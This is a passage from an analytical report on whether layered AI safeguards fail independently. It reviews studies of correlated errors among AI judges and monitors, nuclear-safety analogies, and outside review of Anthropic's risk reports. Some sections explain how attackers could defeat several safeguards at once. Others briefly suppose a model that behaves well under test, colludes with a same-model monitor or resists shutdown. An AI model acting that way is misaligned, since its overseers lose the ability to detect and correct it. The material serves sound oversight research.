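The second claim contains the assumption of independence. A developer that has tested the classifier only on dangerous requests in general has no direct evidence for this claim. If the classifier actually misses 20% of the requests that get past the model, the joint miss rate is 0.01 × 0.2, or one in 500. This gap is easy to see when the claims are written out, but hard to see when a developer says only that "multiple layers of defence" protect the model. The third claim is about scope, and Anthropic's contractor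 platforms would have made it false.

A safety case can also have a common-cause failure if several of its claims depend on one premise. Anthropic's August report uses eight claims to support its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning that leaves no trace for a monitor to read. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. The eight claims are therefore less reassuring than eight independent claims would be.

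### The complaint that AI has borrowed only the form

Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and AI researchers often justify adopting it by citing its record in such industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this justification fails if AI researchers don't also use those industries' techniques.

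Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers start their safety cases too late. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model and argue that tests have found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as pre-training, because the stages affect each other.

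Both complaints apply to claims of independence. A developer decides early whether a monitor will share a base model, training data or a written policy with the model it watches. By the time the developer writes the case, changing any of these may be too expensive, and then it can only argue that the sharing doesn't matter. A case divided by component also has no natural place for a failure that affects several components at once.

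Another criticism is that safety cases can omit the reasoning that links evidence to a claim. One published AI example puts test evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. A developer could likewise put separate test results for two safeguards under a claim about their joint miss rate and leave out the argument connecting them, which is the part a reviewer most needs to examine. Feakins and colleagues warn that without proper risk management, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

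The criticism is fair, although its targets are mostly research papers and sketches that were never meant to support a real release. Buhl and colleagues had already described the method for AI as early-stage, and they acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the industries that have used them for decades. Copying those industries more closely wouldn't be enough. EDF and AREVA had a long nuclear tradition to draw on and still made a claim of independence they could not support. They gave it up because a regulator examined it and could refuse approval.

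### What an outside reviewer changed

AI developers have no equivalent of that regulator, but outside review has already changed one developer's account of its risks. Although the example concerns the speed of AI research, not the independence of safeguards, it shows what a reviewer can learn from evidence the public never sees.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate.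 It objected to the size and wording of a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

The public version of the August report said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was technically consistent with that number, but gave readers little idea of how close the number was to the threshold.

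In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors in its S-1 securities filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. METR may not have caused this change, but the public now had a different account from the one it received in August.

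Reviewers had more access in November than in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of the same report, relied only on the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For the November review, METR saw extensive internal data and spoke to researchers. It controlled its own conclusions and could disclose whether they depended on material that Anthropic had removed.

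METR used that last right in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep the information from other AI developers. Evidence about safeguards could also need redacting, because a list of the attacks that defeat both a model and its monitor would be useful to an attacker. Nuclear applicants also keep parts of their analyses confidential, as KEPCO and KHNP did with the APR1400, but the NRC's reviewers can read the full version before they decide.

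## How independent are AI safeguards when they are measured?

Researchers have rarely counted how often two AI safeguards miss the same dangerous case. Yang made the most direct count by testing safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. Operators often use several of these checks in a row because an agent with access to software tools can delete a company's database in a single step. Two AI judges missed the same actions far more often than they would have if their misses were independent, but an AI judge and a set of fixed rules did not.

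### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules

Yang tested two kinds of safeguards, the 174 text patterns described earlier and four AI judges, on 1,119 proposed actions with known correct verdicts. The safeguards should have blocked 560 of the actions and only warned about 180. The other 379 were harmless. Each judge read an action and answered "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which refers the action to a person. Three of the judges were Claude models and the fourth came from OpenAI. The judges did not see the written description attached to each action, because 126 of the descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the correct verdict.

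The table shows the results for two pairs, counting a referral to a person as a catch.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The two judges each missed 59 dangerous actions, and 29 of these were the same. So when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time, instead of the roughly one time in ten expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed only seven (12%) of the 59 actions missed by the safeguard paired with them, which is close to their miss rate on all dangerous actions.

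### How many layers a pair is worth

Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". If *n* independent safeguards each miss a share *g* of dangerous cases, together they miss *g* multiplied by itself *n* times. The measure works backwards from the observed joint miss rate to find *n*:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two safeguards is the square root of their product. For the two judges, *g* is 0.105, so:

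n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 2.96 / 2.25 ≈ 1.3

The second judge therefore added about a third as much as an independent one would have. For the rules and the judge, *g* is about 0.119 and *n* is 2.06, slightly above 2 because the pair missed a little less than independence would predict. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.21 and 1.57 independent layers, and the rules with one judge to between 1.80 and 2.13.

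The judges' joint miss rate corresponds to a beta factor (β) of about 0.46. That is slightly higher than the 0.429 that Bao and colleagues estimated for reactor processors running identical software, even though the two judges were different models.

The measure can mislead if one safeguard is much weaker than the other. Suppose one misses 50% of dangerous cases and the other 5%, and the weaker one misses everything the stronger one misses. The weaker safeguard then adds nothing, but the formula gives 1.6 layers. Yang therefore publishes each result alongside the pair's lowest possible value, which assumes that its failures overlap completely. For the two judges in the table, that value is 1.0, so their 1.3 is a small but real gain.

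Adding a fourth judge to a panel of three helped less than adding the rules. For each of the four possible panels of three, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the panel missed but the rules or the fourth judge caught. Across the four panels, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22, with referrals counted as misses.

A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to the other safeguards. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that the panels had missed. Every judge had already blocked nearly all of the additional actions it caught. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own still caught nine that the panels had missed. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a safeguard had improved even if the whole system was no safer.

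### How far the result can be trusted

The evidence that the rules and the judges fail independently is weaker than it appears from the figures, because it rests on only seven joint misses. With so few, the pair's true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang set a statistical test in advance for declaring the rules and a judge independent, and none of the four pairs passed. The study therefore did not establish independence, though it also found no sign that the failures are linked.

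The rules also had an advantage on most of the test cases, because Yang's project had tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and added more after failures on the second. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions on these two sets, but 52.9% on the third, which covered cloud systems and other areas they were not written for. With a miss rate that high, a safeguard would let through about half of the dangerous actions that another safeguard missed, even if the two were fully independent.

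Yang then tested the safeguards on 558 risky pieces of code that another team had collected. Every safeguard missed most of them. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and two judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with a judge than a second judge did, but they were only about halfway to independence.

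Some of the study's conclusions depended on whether referring a dangerous action to a person counts as catching it. One judge answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. That judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a person is on duty to stop the ones it refers, the best result of the four judges, but 9.8% if nobody is. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five conclusions, and counting them as catches always favoured the judge that made the most referrals. For example, this judge seemed to catch 21 actions that the other three missed, but eight of those were referrals. The main finding did not change, as the two judges in the table were worth 1.3 layers under either rule.

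Because the vendor changed the model without announcing it, a substitute version of one judge handled 79% of the dangerous actions in the third set but only 32% of those in the first, so comparing the sets partly meant comparing two models. In 36 of the 50 affected batches, the only sign of the change was a log field naming the model that had answered. Yang had planned to analyse only the version that answered most often, but dropped this plan because it would have discarded half the dangerous actions.

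When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, the miss rates changed a great deal. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on four harmless ones. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms. Two judges still failed together much more often than a judge and the rules did, so this difference is more trustworthy than any single miss rate. However, all the figures come from a fixed list of actions, and nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards.

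### Shared mistakes across language models

Studies covering far more language models help explain why two AI judges miss the same things. These studies are indirect evidence about safeguards because they mostly test models on exam questions instead of dangerous actions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 13% for random errors. On the second leaderboard they did so 60% of the time. Random errors there would match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options.

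These baselines slightly understate how often unrelated models would give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But temptation alone can hardly explain the most extreme cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, yet the two models both failed about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

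Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors than others. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The measure asks how much of the remaining room for agreement the models use up:

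similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more often than they would if they were independent. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for those models' actual accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% of the time, against 51% for the Llama model). An AI monitor might be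 similarly lenient towards a model that resembles it, because it would be misled by the same mistakes.

More recent models show the same tendency. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

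effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the total above about 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of the 51 items may be ambiguous, since the human annotators often disagreed. Kohli's formula describes a majority vote, so its result is not directly comparable with Yang's layers, where a single safeguard can block an action. But the 51 items matter for both arrangements, because adding more of the same judges would not have caught them.

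Models' errors are also correlated when they estimate numbers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on rough numerical estimates. Errors were not noticeably more similar between models from the same family than between other models.

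### Do errors converge as models improve?

Both 2025 studies concluded that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, and found that mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

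*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on picking the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Five smaller models with published weights were right about 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

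Better models can have more correlated errors without failing together more often. Two judges with the same error rate *e* and error correlation *r* are both wrong at a rate of e² + r × e × (1 − e). The table applies this formula to the published averages.

| | Three leading models | Five smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 8% | 34% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Joint error rate of two judges if independent | 0.6% | 11.6% |
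| Joint error rate of two judges with this correlation | 4.8% | 16.0% |

Two leading models are much safer together than two small ones. But multiplying the models' individual error rates understates their joint error rate by a factor of seven or more for the leading models, compared with about 1.4 for the small ones. As models improve, this calculation may become less accurate even while the safeguards get better.

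The convergence varied across questions and models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three leading models still shared many errors, with a correlation of 0.60, but the correlation among three Gemini models was 0.32, barely above the small models' 0.29. Hossain and colleagues also compared two groups of models at one moment, which is weaker evidence than following models as they improve. They did not find the cause of the convergence. To test one possible explanation, they gave three small models extra training on human preferences, and the correlation fell slightly. For AI-written programs, Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend, with stronger models sharing fewer failures. The newer evidence supports convergence among AI judges on some tasks, but does not show that it happens generally.

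### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Developers also rely on the training that is supposed to make a model safe in the first place. Nobody has measured how often different training techniques fail together, and for dangers from AI systems that don't exist yet nobody can. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to reason it out instead. They took seven techniques and judged whether each would be vulnerable to seven conditions, which they call failure modes:

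- **Cost:** making the system safe is so expensive, or weakens it so much, that developers won't do it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in training, a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people.
- **Narrow training:** a small amount of bad training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
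- **Evaluation:** checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | Capability, deception, narrow training, evaluation, generalisation |
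| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers against written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, narrow training, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and adjust a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
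| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then train a stronger system on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The three easiest techniques to adopt share five of the seven failure modes, so a developer that combined them would get less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a promising pair because dangerous generalisation is the only weakness they share in the table, but it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

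This is a theoretical judgement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory and uncertain. Some entries in their table are debatable even by the paper's own account. For iterated amplification, the table lists neither deception nor collusion, although the text describes both as risks. Knowing that two techniques share a failure mode is also not enough to determine how often they would fail together, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed for mistakes that several programs shared. The comparison is most useful as a list of questions to ask a developer that claims its training techniques back each other up.

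### Which differences seem to buy independence?

Safeguards may fail together partly because some cases are hard for all of them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If so, buying the second safeguard from another company won't help much. Estimates of difficulty's role vary widely. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how the study measured it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71–83% of the association among seven safeguards around a single model to difficulty. Kohli found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

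Part of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "hard". Kohli called an item hard if people disagreed about it, whereas Yang called an action hard if other safeguards missed it. A case can be easy for people and hard for every language model, which is a good reason to include a safeguard that isn't a language model.

Using models from different vendors adds little independence. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, the average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among models from Google alone. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but pairing it with any of the other judges was equivalent to only 1.3 to 1.4 independent layers. A likely reason is that companies train on much of the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that AI systems checking each other's work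 can share, and notes that changing the vendor fully addresses only one of them.

Pairing models of very different ability looks better than pairing two leading models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading and smaller models had a correlation of only 0.07. Their averages imply that a leading model and a small one would both err on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for two leading models, even though the small model is wrong three times as often as a leading one. The gain is modest, however. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the number of effective votes, but the majority verdict of just three leading models was more accurate than that of all eleven. As a safeguard, a weak model would probably also block more harmless requests.

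Measuring how differently models write might help a developer choose ones that are less likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to estimate how much structure each pair's answers shared. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. The pairs that differed most in structure had about half as much correlated failure as the pairs that differed least. Differences in the meaning of the answers showed no such pattern. The link with structure was fairly weak after they controlled for the models' ability and the answers' meaning, and they did not test whether choosing models this way makes a system safer.

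The most promising way to make safeguards independent is to use ones that work differently. Fixed rules don't learn from text, so there is no obvious reason they would overlook the same actions as a language model. Ghanem makes a similar argument for conventional program analysers and mathematical proofs, but only for the kinds of fault they cover, and presents the central claims as hypotheses to test. Nuclear engineers similarly ranked using a different technology above using a different manufacturer.

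The direct measurements behind this come mainly from Yang and use one main set of rules. The advantage shrank by about half on another team's cases. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage extends to other mechanisms, such as limits on an agent's permissions. These studies also don't isolate the effect of a shared written policy. The evidence against multiplying the miss rates of two AI judges is much stronger, because it comes from several research groups, many models and several kinds of task.

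## Which parts of nuclear practice carry over to AI?

Two AI judges that check the same action tend to miss the same dangers, and nuclear regulators presume the same of identical reactor channels. This similarity does not by itself make nuclear rules suitable for AI, because each rule depends on some condition that holds in a reactor. For example, operators can serve as a backup only because some accidents leave them time to act. An AI regulator can borrow a rule if its condition also holds for AI or if something else can take the place of that condition.

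### What each rule depends on

The presumption that identical parts fail together depends on knowing which parts are identical. A nuclear applicant can look this up in its records. Copies of one AI model are just as easy to identify, but deciding what else should count as identical is harder. With ordinary programs, an engineer can read the lines that differ. Two models adapted from the same base model differ in billions of numbers, which nobody can interpret well enough to tell which blind spots the models share. Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. An AI regulator would therefore have to presume that any two safeguards fail together if both are language models, and let developers rebut this by testing both on the same cases.

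Putting the burden of proof on the applicant works in nuclear regulation because the applicant has the evidence and needs the regulator's approval. AI developers also have the evidence, since they know how they built their safeguards, but they can usually release a model even if they can't support their claim. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that they keep certain risks below set thresholds. Without such a requirement, a regulator can still count two safeguards as one if the developer hasn't shown that they are independent, but this matters to the developer only if some decision depends on the count.

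The search for shared resources and tools works in a nuclear plant because the plant has a finite set of equipment and drawings of how it connects. Much of an AI service can be searched the same way. A developer can trace which safeguards use the same server, vendor, written policy or software setting. Such a search could have exposed the setting that turned off two safeguards on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn against drawing a system's boundary too narrowly. They would include how a service distributes updates, and cite the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. But no such search can find blind spots that two models share because they learned from similar training data.

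Engineers can analyze what happens if a reactor's protection software fails because they can calculate what the reactor will do without it, whatever bug caused the failure. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity show whether the reactor is in a safe state, so engineers don't need to follow every detail inside the core.

Some AI systems allow a similar analysis. If an agent's account can only read one database and edit draft files, engineers can list the worst it could do even if every AI monitor missed it. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen is different, because the harm depends on what the user does next. A regulator can still assume that every filter fails and ask what other obstacles the user would face, such as the need for a laboratory, but the answer will be expert opinion rather than a calculation.

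Grading effort by risk is easy in a reactor because each piece of equipment has a known job. It is harder for a general-purpose model, which might draft emails for one customer and control machinery for another. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, and point out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own. This suggests grading each use of a model rather than the model itself.

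The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have discussed grading of this kind for AI in their own industry. Their joint paper (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) covers managing systems according to the consequences of AI failure and the AI's level of autonomy, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. The paper sets no requirements and is not guidance. An AI regulator would also have to consider scale, because a minor risk may become intolerable when millions of people use the same system.

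A manual override protects a reactor if the operator's signal bypasses the failed software and if shutting down makes the plant safer. The first condition also applies to AI. An operator can cancel an agent's passwords or cut its server's power, provided the command does not pass through anything the agent controls. Stopping is usually safe for a chatbot, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave them unusable. No override can recall an answer a user has already saved, or a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

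### Attackers and uncooperative models

Reactor software fails by accident, but people attack AI safeguards on purpose. An attacker can search for inputs that defeat every safeguard at once, so safeguards that would rarely fail together by accident may do so under attack. A reader raised this objection to an article in the online magazine Foom about Dung and Mai's study of alignment techniques, and argued that AI safety should learn only from fields with intelligent adversaries. The article's author accepted the criticism.

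The objection is serious. If one wording in 10,000 gets a dangerous request past two independent safeguards, an automated attacker that tries 10,000 unrelated wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.

Attacks get easier if the system reveals which safeguard blocked a request. If one wording in 100 defeats each safeguard, an attacker needs about 100 tries to get past one of them. Another 100 or so may be enough to find an addition that defeats the other, if the two wordings can be combined. That is about 200 tries in total instead of 10,000, even though the safeguards fail independently on ordinary requests.

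A model that works against its overseers could be harder to guard against than an outside attacker. It might behave well during the tests that measure how often its safeguards fail together, or cooperate with a monitor built on the same model. Test results would then be weak evidence of how the safeguards perform when the model has a reason to evade them.

Diversity can still help against attackers by making them work harder. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) acknowledges that many people doubt its value against systematic attack, but argues that probability remains a valid way to study security and that some basic findings from safety research apply. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini) models the effort an adversary has to make. An AI regulator should therefore ask how long skilled attackers who know the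 design need to defeat all the safeguards together, as well as what share of a fixed set of cases gets through.

Nuclear regulation also covers deliberate attacks. Designers plan for a set of worst-case events called the design basis, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that its security counterpart, the "design basis threat", describes the attackers a site must withstand. Ee and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, a catalogue of attackers' known methods. They would limit public access to it so that attackers could not use it as a manual.

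An analysis that assumes the safeguards have failed also covers attacks, because it does not depend on why they failed. It covers an uncooperative model as well, since an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, whatever its aims, if the permission system is secure. Dung and Mai left monitoring and similar controls out of their comparison of training techniques, but considered them promising additions because they work so differently from those techniques.

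A nuclear coping analysis makes favourable assumptions, such as normal plant conditions and one accident at a time. These assumptions are unsafe when there is an attacker, who can cause several failures at once and choose a night when no human reviewer is on duty. A coping analysis for AI should therefore assume the worst about anything an attacker could influence.

### Missing limits and moving targets

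AI also has no agreed list of accidents and no equivalent of the radiation dose limit. The missing limit is the easier problem, because the nuclear limit was itself a choice. Bloomfield and Rushby describe tolerable risk as a social and political question, which Britain addressed through a public inquiry into nuclear safety and a published account of how its regulator makes decisions. Tolerance also varies between technologies. Bloomfield and Rushby mention one judgement that the public is 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by self-driving cars than of deaths in accidents caused by human drivers. A legislature or regulator could likewise choose a limit for a particular AI harm.

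The missing list of harms is harder to replace. Reactor designers can use one extreme event to cover many smaller ones, because a wall that withstands the largest credible tsunami also withstands smaller waves. AI harms have no such order, so a chatbot that refuses the most dangerous question about pathogens may still help with a new kind of fraud. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest studying representative applications in detail. This would give a regulator specific cases to analyse, but no basis for conclusions about harms that nobody had listed.

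Nobody can exhaustively test a large AI model or most reactor software. The important difference is that engineers can work out how a conventional program behaves by reading it, while with a learned model they mostly have to observe its answers. Bloomfield and Rushby think random testing and red-teaming give "very low confidence".

A developer can respond by relying on something simpler than the model. Suppose a gate lets an agent make a payment only if the amount is below a limit, the recipient is on an approved list and a manager has signed. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, and a tester can quickly check them all. The test would show how the gate responds to each combination, but not whether someone had stolen the manager's password.

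The speed of AI development is another problem. The NRC took more than three years to approve the Limerick upgrade, and an AI developer may replace its models several times in that time. Evidence about one pair of models may not apply to their successors. But retesting AI safeguards is much cheaper than testing a reactor, so a regulator could require new joint tests after every significant change. The tests would need new cases, because Yang's rules did far better on actions their developers had tuned them for than on unfamiliar ones.

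Developers would also have to keep the written argument up to date. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to update assurance cases frequently, and describe an American defence research programme that sponsored tools to automate parts of certification, though some of these tools are still immature. A simple guard such as the payment gate reduces the work because it can stay the same when the model behind it changes.

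Dung and Mai also suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method less likely to cause this. A nuclear reviewer would ask for proof that the reserve method works before anyone relied on it.

People may be too slow to act as a backup. The APR1400 analysis did not rely on operators to act in the first 30 minutes, and an AI agent could take hundreds of actions in that time. As in nuclear practice, if people need more time to respond than they have, the developer must provide an automatic safeguard.

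AI has one advantage here, because many of its actions can wait. Software can hold a payment or a deletion until a person approves it, whereas a reactor core keeps producing heat even after shutdown. But waiting for approval causes delays, and reviewers who see hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them carefully.

### The case for simple guards

The objection that AI often has no simple safeguard to fall back on bears directly on the central argument of Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who want developers to put less trust in AI models and more in the systems around them. Both have spent decades assessing critical computer systems, and Rushby co-authored the theorem about a "possibly perfect" channel.

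Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confidently anyone can judge its safety. A developer might have a system that fails once in a million uses but be unable to show it. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that adding a different, separately developed component makes a system more reliable overall, but it is very hard to say by how much, or to show that it helps in a particular case. Diversity therefore probably raises safety more than it raises justified confidence.

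An example from Dung and Mai shows how large the uncertainty can be. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together.

A simple guard can raise both safety and confidence, and works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A hospital might need an AI model to plan its operating schedule, but a short conventional program can check that no surgeon is due in two rooms at once. Engineers can read the whole program, test it thoroughly and perhaps prove that it is correct. A correct program catches every such clash, however the model produced the schedule.

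Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that engineers cannot confirm that failures are independent but can justify modest confidence in their independence. They also find it hard to regard guardrails inside a model as independent of that model. In their 2025 paper, they compare relying on adjustments to the model to having a fox guard a henhouse.

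Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, urge governments to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, especially for high-risk uses. They concede that a monitor may itself need AI. A monitor for a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise pedestrians, which conventional software does badly. In such cases, they want the monitor to differ from the system it checks and to be demonstrably more reliable.

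The preference for guards is sound, but guards may protect against less than people hope. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its specification. The accidents came from mistakes in deciding what the system should do. The designers of the Boeing 737 Max, for example, had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. A guard that meets its specification could likewise enforce the wrong rule. Yang's fixed rules were easy to inspect, yet they missed more than half of the dangerous actions in areas they were not written for.

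Guards also work much better for restricting actions than for filtering text. A developer can write a precise rule about which files an agent may delete, but not one that separates a dangerous explanation of virology from a harmless one. For chatbots, the only workable filter is often another AI model, and its independence has to be measured.

In October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby also dismissed artificial general intelligence as remote and thought regulators paid too much attention to catastrophic risks. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic a year later makes that forecast harder to defend, but it doesn't weaken the argument for guards. More capable models give regulators more reason to want safeguards that don't depend on the models' cooperation.

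### Is a reactor the right comparison?

Some researchers think the nuclear comparison is misleading altogether. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use it and summarised the main criticisms. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon is a narrow technology. Software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, which moves quickly, and countries do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

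Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, show which policies are likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but copying a nuclear rule is justified only if the condition that makes the rule work also holds for AI.

Many of the criticisms also concern weapons and treaties, which raise different problems from reactor safety. Inspectors may struggle to find a secret AI project abroad, but a regulator reviewing a company's safeguards already knows where they are. The criticisms about speed and disagreement over risk do apply, because they affect how long evidence stays valid and who sets the limits. The studies on domestic safety regulation are the closest to reactor protection of the four groups in the review, and Hatz finds them fairly optimistic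 about adapting proven methods.

Ee and colleagues prefer cybersecurity as the main model for AI because it has more material on changing threats. Cybersecurity also has better methods for finding out how someone might break a safeguard, but nuclear practice has stricter requirements for what else protects the public after one breaks.

### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

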